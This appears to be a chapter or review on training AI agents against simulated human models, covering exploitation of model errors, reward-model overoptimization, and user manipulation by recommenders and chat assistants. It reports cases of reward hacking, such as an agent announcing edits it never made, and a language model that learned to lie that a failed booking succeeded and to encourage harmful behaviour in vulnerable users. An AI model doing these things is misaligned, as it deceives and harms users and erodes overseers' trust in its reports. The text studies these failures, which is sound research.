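One remedy is to retrain the judge as the simulator changes. The judge in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) is a discriminator, a small network that estimates whether a user's messages are real or simulated. If the simulator overuses a reply, the retrained discriminator can learn to treat that reply as a sign of simulation.

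The total reward for a conversation was

reward = quality · (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the messages convey. Naturalness is 1 if the simulator fools the discriminator and 0 if it doesn't. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation after conveying everything and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too soon. For example, a simulator that fools the discriminator but leaves after conveying four of five requirements earns 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. One that conveys all five and then ends the conversation, but doesn't fool the discriminator, earns 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2.

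When the discriminator was fixed, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The researchers therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. They also tried language models as judges and tested each version with other detectors. In the table, a conversation passes if it fools at least one of three detectors. It is valid if it also conveys at least 80% of the requirements, ends properly and has none of the basic faults.

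| Version | Sounds natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Language model rates naturalness from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Language model compares with a real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 100% | 80.2% |

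Three of the naturalness rewards produced worse results than using no naturalness reward. *ToolTurns* (2026) suggests why a language model can be a poor judge of realism. Its automated judge gave simulated users a higher average score (0.851) than the reference dialogues (0.772), partly because it mistook cooperative, wordy messages for fluent ones.

UserLM-2.0 is a clear improvement on earlier simulators, the best of which produced 14.1% valid conversations. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much newer assistant than those in the customer-service study, produced 6.7% with a role-playing prompt. But most of the gain came from staying on task, since the fine-tuned model already sounded natural before reinforcement learning. Naturalness got worse on the strictest test, which used a detector trained to recognise one particular simulator. The detector's average estimated probability that a conversation was real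 fell from 25% to 9%, compared with 96% for real users. When the user had seven requirements to convey, only 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid.

### Calibrating the simulator before training the agent

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, studied how a simulator's errors affect the agent's training. They proved a bound that resembles the one for behaviour cloning. Let δᵢ measure the difference between the simulator's and real users' responses at turn i, starting from i = 0, in a conversation of T turns. If no turn can earn or lose more than R, then

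|average total reward with people − average total reward with simulator| ≤ R · Σᵢ (T − i) · δᵢ

An early error matters more because it changes the rest of the conversation. If δ is 0.1 at every turn, doubling the conversation from five turns to ten raises the bound from 1.5R to 5.5R.

The researchers fine-tuned a simulator on sample conversations, froze it and trained an assistant against it. Accuracy on a mathematics tutoring task was 91.5%, compared with 89.3% when the simulator had only a role-playing prompt. Results varied enough between runs that this difference could be chance. The effect was larger on document editing, where training with the prompted simulator lowered the score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 34.6.

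The experiment shows that matching a simulator to its target can help, but no real people took part. The "human" messages used for calibration came from Qwen3-235B, a larger language model.

### What simulated users are still good for

Researchers who have measured these faults still recommend simulators for some purposes. In the customer-service study, Zhou and colleagues call them valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. They suggest first comparing many agents with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the developer knows not to rely on the simulated results.

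Naous and colleagues see simulation as a way to find flaws that affect many users, and would still work with real experts in fields such as law, science and creative writing. Low cost is a large part of simulation's appeal. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol. UserLM-2.0 costs less because it is a small model and more of its conversations are valid.

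A simulator can also be useful in one role and unrealistic in another. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing someone who searches for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. But when the same model judged which search results were relevant, the ranking of search systems based on its judgements had a rank correlation of up to 0.91 with the official ranking. A developer who needs only the ranking may not need realistic messages.

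A simulator must meet a higher standard when it is used to train an agent, because the agent adapts to whatever the simulator does. Phan and colleagues therefore also judge their simulator, MIMESIS, by how well agents trained with it perform with other simulated users.

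## Planning against the model: how errors are exploited

Once developers have a model of human behaviour, they use it to work out what the agent should do. The agent can plan by searching while it is in use, or developers can train it beforehand by reinforcement learning.

At each step, a searching agent lists its possible actions and simulates what would follow each one, using the human model to predict the person's reactions. It takes the action with the highest average reward, sees what the person actually does, and searches again. Simulating every sequence of actions soon becomes impossible. With six actions for each player, as in the cooking game, there are 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, sequences over four timesteps. Search programs therefore look only a few steps ahead or sample some of the possible reactions.

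With reinforcement learning, the agent and the human model run through many rollouts, and the algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more probable. The trained policy then responds without simulating anything. One common algorithm for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and gives attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, the advantage

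Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose an agent has eight conversations with a simulated user and fails in seven, getting a reward of 0 each time. In the eighth it happens to ask an oddly worded question, and the simulated user gives away the solution, which real users would not do. That conversation gets a reward of 1, so its advantage is about 2.6, while each of the others has an advantage of about −0.4. Training makes everything the agent wrote in the eighth conversation more likely, including the odd question. The agent then asks the question more often in later rollouts, and training reinforces it again each time it works.

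Model exploitation occurs when an agent gains reward through an error in the human model, and the gain disappears with real people. Both planning methods can produce it without being designed to find errors, because they keep whatever scores highest, whether the score comes from a good idea or an error.

### The agent chooses the situations

Planning creates a distribution shift of its own, because it favours the situations where the model predicts high reward.

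Suppose that in an editing assistant's records, 98% of its announcements that an edit was finished were true, and users accepted those edits. In the other 2%, nothing had changed and users objected. A crude model that always predicts acceptance is right 98% of the time. If the agent gets a reward of 10 for acceptance and a penalty of 3 for the time an edit takes, then in rollouts against this model it earns 7 for making the edit and announcing it, but 10 for announcing it without making it. The agent learns to skip the edit, so every conversation becomes one of the cases the model gets wrong, and the agent earns nothing with real users.

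Wang and colleagues, who calibrated a simulator before training an assistant, describe similar faults in prompted simulators, which tended to accept flawed work or reveal the correct answer too early. Training with a prompted simulator lowered the assistant's document-editing score, and its average output grew from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens. The reward compared the final document with a target text, so the simulator's approval did not directly raise it. If the assistant exploited the simulator, it more likely did so through leaked answers, since the simulator could see the target. But training with the same kind of simulator improved results in mathematics tutoring, so a faulty simulator doesn't always make training harmful.

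Their bound on the gap between simulated and real reward also depends on the agent, because it uses the simulator's errors in the conversations that agent would have with people. Training changes the agent, so errors measured before training don't give the bound for the trained agent.

Some planners also choose the person's actions. In driving, such a planner looks for the best pair of paths for the robot car and the human-driven car. It may find that the robot car can turn across traffic at once if the oncoming driver brakes. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) calls this approach acceptable when the human behaves as planned but risky otherwise. Averaging over the driver's possible reactions is safer, but the average is only as accurate as the predicted probabilities.

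### The best-looking plan is usually overrated

Choosing between plans creates a further problem, even if the human model overestimates plans as often as it underestimates them. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans, each truly worth 10, and the model's errors shift each estimate by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, even though it is no better than the others.

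Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives 5.015 as the average distance between the lowest and highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. By symmetry, the highest lies half that distance above the mean, or about 2.51. The winning plan therefore looks worth

10 + 2 × 2.51 ≈ 15

on average, but it yields 10. With only ten plans the winner would look worth about 13, and with 10,000 nearly 18. More search makes the agent more optimistic without making it any better.

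Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Running more rollouts doesn't remove it here, because that averages out the randomness in each simulation but not the human model's error, which is the same every time.

Plans usually do differ in value, which makes planning worthwhile. Let μ be the average true value of the plans, V the variance of their true values and N the variance of the errors. If both are normal and independent, a plan with estimate x is truly worth, on average,

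μ + (x − μ) · V / (V + N)

If the true values in the example also have a standard deviation of 2, then V = N = 4. The best-looking of 100 plans now appears to be worth about 17.1 but is really worth about 13.5. The agent gains 3.5 over a random choice, half the gain it predicted. In a 2007 correction to their simulated results, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values become more spread out.

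Under these assumptions, a higher estimate still means a higher true value on average. Planning harder can therefore achieve less than the model predicts, but it doesn't make the chosen plan worse on average. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 hits a fault in the human model, so that it appears to be worth 100 but is really worth 0. An agent that compares ten plans has only a 1% chance of including such a plan, so it usually finds a useful one instead. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 plans and to nearly 100% with 10,000.

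### The same pattern in reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) first measured this rise and fall in detail, using learned reward models. To avoid the expense of human ratings, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised language models against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

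The simplest method they tested was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This moves the system away from its original behaviour by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where α measures the initial benefit and β the harm from optimising too far. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.2. The true reward is about 0.99 for the best of 16 answers, peaks at 1.25 for the best of 1,400 and falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted what happened at 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. Larger reward models and more data raised the true reward and reduced the harm.

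*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation persists across these methods and best-of-n selection.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

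√(min(log M, K))

If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would increase the data-limited gain by only 41%. The formula also implies that developers should let the agent move further from its starting point only as log M grows. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to using noisy information to pick the best of many normally distributed values, much like choosing among the 100 plans. The formula fitted their experimental results well, although for the smallest reward model log M fitted almost as well as its square root. Another large reward model, rather than people, supplied the preferences in these experiments.

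These results are only indirect evidence about human models, because a reward model scores a finished answer, while an error in a human model can change the rest of a conversation or game. Experiments with human models are needed to show whether the same thing happens with them.

### Hanabi: a best response to 240,000 games

In Hanabi, two players who can't see their own cards try to build five coloured stacks, each in order from 1 to 5. They earn a point for each correct card, up to 25. They use one of eight tokens to give a hint about colour or number, and lose one of three lives when they play a wrong card. If they lose all three lives, their score drops to 0.

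Hu and colleagues collected about 240,000 unfiltered two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. The average score in the training games was 15.88. A clone trained on them predicted 63.6% of people's moves in held-out games and averaged 19.72 points when playing with itself. It beat the human average partly because it always played its most probable move.

Hu and colleagues then trained an ordinary best response to the clone by reinforcement learning. It averaged 23.19 points with the clone, almost 3.5 more than the clone earned with itself. They thought this score was suspiciously high for a team with such a weak player, even though a skilled partner should raise it. They suspected the agent had learned unusual moves that happened to make the clone play better. For example, the clone has to respond somehow to a hint that people never give in a particular situation. If its response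 happens to be useful, the agent can adopt the hint as a private signal, but the same hint would only confuse a human partner.

Their alternative, piKL3, has three parts. They first used piKL to turn the clone into players of different skill, as described earlier. This took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors and produced 250,000 games, which they used to train a new human model. The new model averaged between 21.8 and 22.7 points when paired with itself, depending on the skill setting.

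Next they changed how the agent learned. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent estimates the value Q of each action from the reward r it receives and the value of the best action in the next situation s′:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′)

Hu and colleagues kept the update but changed the choice of a′. With C for the original clone, a′ became the action with the highest value of

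Q(s′, a′) + λ · log C(a′ | s′)

The logarithm is very negative for moves that people almost never make. With their setting of λ = 0.1, if the clone gives one move a probability of 50% and another 0.1%, the rare move must be worth at least 0.1 × ln(500), or about 0.62 points, more than the common one before the agent will choose it. The agent can still depart from human play when the benefit is large, but it is unlikely to do so for the small gains that a quirk in the human model might produce. Keeping to familiar moves also keeps the game in situations like those the human model was trained on.

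The third part was search during the game, to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions. Before each move, the agent guessed its own hidden cards many times and ran 5,000 simulated continuations, with the human model as its partner. The search was strongly biased towards the trained policy, so it changed the move mainly when it found a much better one. Because the search also relies on a human model, it could in principle exploit that model's errors, but the bias towards the trained policy limits this risk.

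### What happened with human partners

In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with a human expert, one with the plain best response and one with piKL3, in random order and without knowing which partner they had. Each expert had played for more than 500 hours. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

| Players | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
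|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The plain best response also did better than human experts as a partner for strangers. It was still useful to people, especially beginners and intermediate players, despite any errors it had exploited in the clone. But the standard errors are large, so chance could explain some or all of either agent's lead over the experts.

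There was no clear difference between piKL3 and the plain agent. Over 56 games, piKL3 earned about 25 more points in total, but 20 of those came from games with the two newcomers, and it did slightly worse with beginners and intermediate players. Experts did far better with each other than with either agent, probably because they share conventions that are less common on BoardGameArena.

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3's advantage to be clearest with strong players, so they ran a second experiment with only experts. Each expert alternated between the agents for up to 20 games, knew which agent was playing and earned $0.60 per point.

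| Agent | Games | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best response | 111 | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.5% ± 4.0 |
| piKL3 | 113 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 31.9% ± 4.4 |

The gain from regularisation was not statistically significant (p = 0.097 for the score and p = 0.058 for perfect games). These p-values appear to be one-sided, and a two-sided test using the same standard errors would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The evidence for the one-point gain is weak, although a gain of that size matters more than it seems near the top of the scale, where each further point is harder to earn.

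The budget was too small to test the better human model, the search and the modified learning rule separately, so even a real advantage could have come from the first two instead of the learning rule. The study is stronger evidence for training against a model of people than for any particular protection against exploitation.

### A simulated user that was too predictable

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested exploitation more directly, with customer-service agents. The agent had to change a database into a required final state while following company rules. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer.

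They trained the same kind of agent with two versions of this customer that differed only in temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. If an option has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose the customer gives one reply 60% of the time and another 40% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, so the customer gives the first reply about 98% of the time.

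Zeng and colleagues trained one agent with a simulated customer at temperature 0.1 and another with the customer at 1.0. The agent trained at 0.1, where the customer was more predictable, learned faster and earned higher rewards. Its test scores stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but when GPT-4.1 did, its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 kept a stable or improving score with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent.

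The unchanged score with DeepSeek-V3.2 rules out a general failure of training, since the agent was still getting better, or at least no worse, at working with the customer it knew. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it found phrasings that made the simulator give hints or favourable answers. It may instead have become used to one style of message and lost the ability to handle others, without gaining any undeserved reward. The curves would look the same in both cases, and either would be a problem in use. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so the experiment can't show how large the drop would be with people.

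The result also affects how to read LOGIGEN's main finding, that training raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 40.7% to 79.5%. That agent trained with the more varied customer, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. A test with a different customer would better show how much of the gain carries over.

### Staying near human behaviour

The most common protection is to penalise the agent for moving away from some reference policy ρ:

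maximise J(π) − λ · KL(π, ρ)

Here J(π) is the average reward in rollouts. In Hanabi, the reference was a clone of human players, which made sense because the agent and its partner have the same role. A chat assistant's role has no equally obvious human example, so developers usually use the assistant from before reinforcement learning as the reference. This keeps the agent near situations in the existing data if a similar assistant produced that data.

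The penalty makes the agent give up good strategies that the reference rarely uses. In the Hanabi example, the agent would reject a rare move that was truly worth half a point more. The penalty also needs a good reference, and Hu and colleagues name the large amount of human data their method requires as its main limitation.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of risk. Suppose an agent changes its behaviour in 1% of situations, always taking an action there that the reference took one time in 1,000. The average divergence is 0.01 × ln(1,000), or about 0.07, yet the human model could be wrong in those situations. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. In their experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this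 may depend on the training settings. Zeng and colleagues set the penalty to zero in LOGIGEN's main training, so their results don't show whether it would help against an overly predictable customer.

*Contingencies from Observations* adds a term to its search objective that favours plans in which both cars behave in ways that are likely under the learned model. Other terms favour plans that take the robot towards its destination. If the likelihood term is too strong, the robot may reject a manoeuvre that is safe but unusual. The robot may again choose a plan that relies on the other driver being improbably accommodating if the term is too weak.

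### Penalising uncertainty

A planner can also lower its estimates for plans whose results are hard to predict. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. The formula for the 100 plans does this. The adjustment corrects the agent's expectations, but it changes the ranking, and so the decision, only when some estimates are less reliable than others.

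Suppose plans are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Plan A has an estimate of 14 with an error of 1, and plan B an estimate of 15 with an error of 4. The adjusted values are

A: 10 + 4 × 4/(4 + 1) = 13.2

B: 10 + 5 × 4/(4 + 16) = 11

The agent should choose A even though B looked better. For it to do so, the developer has to know how uncertain each estimate is. One way to estimate this is to fit several models of human behaviour and measure how much their predictions differ for each plan. A pessimistic planner then scores each plan by its lowest prediction, or by the average minus some multiple of the spread.

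Disagreement between models doesn't reveal every error, because models fitted to the same recordings can share the same mistake. If none of the recordings shows a user rejecting an unfinished edit, every model may confidently predict acceptance. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which pessimism or groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of one of these studies, such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

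Pessimism, or marking down uncertain plans, also discourages the agent from trying anything new. Swamy and colleagues' robot car received little reward because its model failed to predict that the driver would make room. Pessimism would have given it even less reason to merge and discover this.

### Varying the simulated people

An agent that practises with many different human models can't rely on the quirks of one. LOGIGEN's higher temperature is a simple version of this idea, and Zeng and colleagues also suggest using several language models, different personas and users who interrupt. Training with this variety usually lowers the agent's score with any one simulator, as it did in their experiment, because the agent has to learn behaviour that works with all of them.

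However, training with more difficult users doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. In *Not Every User Says It All*, the simulated customer wrote complete replies, but each sentence had up to a 40% chance of being replaced with "inaudible" before the agent saw it. The researchers trained some agents with complete replies and others with incomplete ones, then tested all of them under both conditions. The table shows the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter agent on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service test described earlier.

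| Replies in training | Tested with complete replies | Tested with 40% of sentences missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| 20% missing | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% |

Practice with incomplete replies made the agent worse with clear users and no better with unclear ones. Mixing the conditions or increasing the difficulty gradually produced no improvement larger than the variation between runs. Telling the agent to expect missing information didn't either, although the agent then asked for that information about five times as often.

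The missing sentences made it harder for the agent to learn which actions had been useful. GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a sensible question and a pointless repeat search count equally. The researchers had the agent write down what it knew and what was missing, and compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same point. On booking tasks, this raised a 2-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8% when replies were incomplete.

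These results are compatible with LOGIGEN's, because the higher temperature gave the agent more varied replies to learn from, whereas the masking removed information it needed. A developer has to decide which differences between people matter, since a varied set of simulators can still leave out the important ones. If every simulator reveals the answer when asked in the same odd way, varying their tone won't stop the agent from learning to ask that way.

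### Stopping early

If real performance rises and then falls, the developer can stop training near the peak. This takes little effort and needs no change to the algorithm, but the training reward doesn't show when to stop. In LOGIGEN's experiment, the training reward stayed high while the score with GPT-4.1 fell. To find the peak, the developer needs a test partner that the agent hasn't trained with, preferably one built from different data.

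Stopping early gives up any useful skills the agent would have learned later. It also doesn't undo exploitation that has already begun, so the best version may still exploit some of the model's errors. And whenever a developer uses the test partner to choose a version, the selection effect returns. If a developer saves 100 versions of an agent and keeps the one that scores highest with a second simulator, that score is probably too high, for the same reason as the estimate for the best of the 100 plans. Testing the chosen version once more, with people who had no part in the choice, gives a fairer estimate.

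## People who adapt, and agents that influence them

A human model that is accurate when developers release an agent can become wrong later, because people learn how the agent behaves and change how they act in response. Most pipelines train the agent as if people will keep acting as they did in the recordings.

Suppose a robot car can leave either a narrow or a wide gap behind the car in front. The narrow gap earns a reward of 7. The wide gap gives a smoother drive and earns 10, but only 2 if another driver cuts in. If drivers cut in with probability q, the wide gap is worth

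10(1 − q) + 2q = 10 − 8q

In the recordings q is 20%, so the wide gap is worth 8.4 and is the best response. After a few weeks, regular commuters notice that the robot car always leaves room, and q rises to 50%, which lowers the value of the wide gap to 6. The robot should have switched when q passed 37.5%.

Refitting the model may help only for a while. The robot switches to narrow gaps, drivers lose the habit of cutting in, and wide gaps become the better choice again until drivers notice and start cutting in again. Escaping this cycle requires a model that predicts how q depends on the robot's own habits. A model with memory could learn this, but only from recordings that follow the same drivers long enough to show them adapting.

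### What people think the agent is doing

People also adjust within a single task by guessing what the agent is about to do. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person and an agent who need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. The person is closer to the hydrant than to the extinguisher. An agent that expects the person to take the nearest tool will make the long trip to the extinguisher itself. But if the person watches the agent and responds, the agent can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the person, which is faster.

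Yu and colleagues' human model has two layers. A behavioural clone predicts how someone moves towards a given goal while ignoring the other player. The belief model assumes that the person expects the agent to move like this clone, and infers the agent's goal g by Bayes' rule:

B(g | moves so far) ∝ λ(g) · π(a₁ | s₁, g) · π(a₂ | s₂, g) · …

Here λ is the person's initial guess and π is the clone. Suppose the agent could be heading for a star or a triangle, and the person initially considers both equally likely. If an agent heading for the star steps right with probability 60%, and one heading for the triangle does so with probability 30%, then one step to the right raises the person's probability for the star to 67%, and three raise it to 89%.

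The researchers tested this in an 8-by-8 grid, where two players who couldn't communicate scored only if they reached goals of the same shape without colliding. In the first experiment, 190 online workers each played 30 games with assigned goals. The clone predicted 79% of the moves of people who weren't in its training data, compared with 45% for a model that assumed people take the shortest route.

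In the second, 300 workers watched short sequences of moves and guessed each player's goal. When the agents did not try to make their goals clear, people were right only 55–60% of the time, little better than chance. People guessed more accurately when the agents had received a bonus in training for moves that revealed their goal to the belief model.

Finally, Yu and colleagues trained agents as partners. With simulated people who inferred the agent's goal, an agent trained with the belief model scored 0.77 and one trained with the plain clone scored 0.66. With simulated people who ignored their partner, the agent trained with the belief model scored 0.58 and the one trained with the plain clone scored 0.63. The belief model is therefore useful only if people watch the agent. In a test with 400 people, the agent trained with the belief model did significantly better than the four alternatives,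 including the agent trained with the plain clone.

This is a little surprising, since people could hardly interpret ordinary movements in the second experiment. Perhaps the agent learned to move in ways that were easier to interpret. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people's behaviour and beliefs stay stable. The model covers how someone reacts during a game, but not what they learn about the agent over months.

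### Training with partners that adapt

Developers could instead train two adapting agents together, but such pairs tend to settle on conventions that only they know. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a version of *Overcooked* where the players must agree on one of three recipes without talking. Agents trained together succeeded in every game with their training partners, but in only 18.75% of games with unfamiliar partners.

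NestRL trains agents in levels and freezes each level before training the next:

- Level 0 consists of hand-written cooks, each with a fixed recipe.
- Level-1 cooks train with the level-0 cooks and stand in for people. They learn to wait, see which recipe their partner is making, and follow.
- The level-2 agent trains with a variety of level-1 cooks, and is the one that will work with people.

Since the lower level can't change while the higher one trains, the two can't develop a private code together. The level-2 agent succeeded in 82% of games with level-1 cooks not seen in training, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with level-0 cooks. Nested training also improved all five existing methods that Biswas and colleagues tried. PACE, for example, rose from 56% to 83%, so training with adaptive partners seems to matter more than the design of the network.

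In a study with 25 people, teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE as originally trained (p = .024). NestRL's results also improved over the five games of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. The study is small, and the level-1 cooks learned to adapt by reinforcement learning, without recordings of people. Biswas and colleagues plan to base future partners on human behaviour.

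NestRL coordinated mainly by taking the lead. It committed to a recipe before its level-1 partner did in about 80% of games, and in 84% of those the partner adopted its choice. The agent had learned that its partners would wait and follow, and it used this to steer them.

### When influence pays

Steering a partner towards a recipe is harmless if every recipe is equally good for the team. But the planning algorithm would steer people towards something they would regret in the same way. Once the human model reacts to the agent, a reward-maximising plan will use those reactions whenever that increases the reward.

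Suppose a news app earns 1 for every click and shows one story a day. A user clicks on local news 30% of the time and on celebrity gossip 10% of the time. After five days of gossip, however, the user acquires a taste for it and clicks 50% of the time. Over N days, where N is at least 5, the two plans earn

local news: 0.3N

gossip: 5 × 0.1 + (N − 5) × 0.5 = 0.5N − 2

An app that plans a week ahead shows local news. One that plans more than ten days ahead shows gossip, which gets 13 clicks over 30 days, compared with 9 for local news. The app's model of human behaviour may be perfectly accurate here, so influence differs from model exploitation, where the gain disappears with real people.

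Much influence is welcome. A car's turn signal changes what other drivers do, and they are glad of it because it accurately shows where the car is going. To decide whether influence is manipulative, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes considering the system's incentives, its intent, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that people can benefit from changing their minds for good reasons. It lists warning signs, which are that an assistant repeatedly hides alternatives, exploits worries the user has disclosed, or steers the user towards an undisclosed objective.

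Manipulation can be more effective when it is covert. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked with a language model that was trying to make their beliefs more negative. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the model's aim on a 100-point scale, but 3.3 points when the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation.

Changes in taste are harder to judge, because the gossip might be something the user enjoys but had never tried. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) shows mathematically that a provider can choose what people consume so that they discover their preferences or keep mistaken ones. The number of clicks doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

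### A recommender that changes its users' tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used the full pipeline to study the news app's problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated the users because they needed to know users' true preferences to check the results. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and it drifted towards whatever taste would be convenient given the items the user expected to see. Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement there.

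The researchers recorded 10,000 histories of ten choices each under a mixture of older recommenders. They trained a neural network on three quarters of these histories to predict each user's next taste and choice. They could then use the model to predict how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody had deployed, and train new recommenders against it.

To judge a shift in taste, they also valued the chosen items by two other standards: the user's initial tastes, and the "natural" tastes the user would have developed if shown items at random. The penalised recommenders maximised the sum of all three values. The table shows how each recommender did with the true simulated users.

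| Recommender | Trained with | Value by current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | True users | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | True users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | True users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-term | Fitted user model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Long-term, penalised | Fitted user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

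The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to a part of the circle where they were easier to satisfy. Their eventual choices had no value by their original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this but gave up some engagement. It worked almost as well when training used the fitted model.

The fitted model overestimated the sum of the three values for the unpenalised recommender trained with it, giving 7.2 when the true sum was 3.4. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so a developer could have used it to identify the harmful one.

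Carroll and colleagues built the environment to reward manipulation and assumed they knew how users choose items. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive can lead to manipulation, but not how often it does in practice. The penalty also discourages changes that users would welcome, such as losing interest in something that was bad for them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight ways of defining what an agent should maximise when people's preferences can change. Each could either permit undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be practical, so this trade-off may be unavoidable.

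*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides some evidence from a real platform that people and recommenders change each other. It reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their changed behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, which nobody had planned. A developer who refits a human model to recent behaviour could likewise make a temporary change last.

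### Language models rewarded by their users

Chat assistants trained on users' ratings have a more direct route to reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, to earn good ratings from simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also wrote the simulated users' replies and, in all but one of the settings, gave their ratings.

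In one setting, the assistant's booking tool failed, and users tended to give a bad rating if they heard about the error. They couldn't see the tool, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead. In another setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the assistant for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

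Few real users would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

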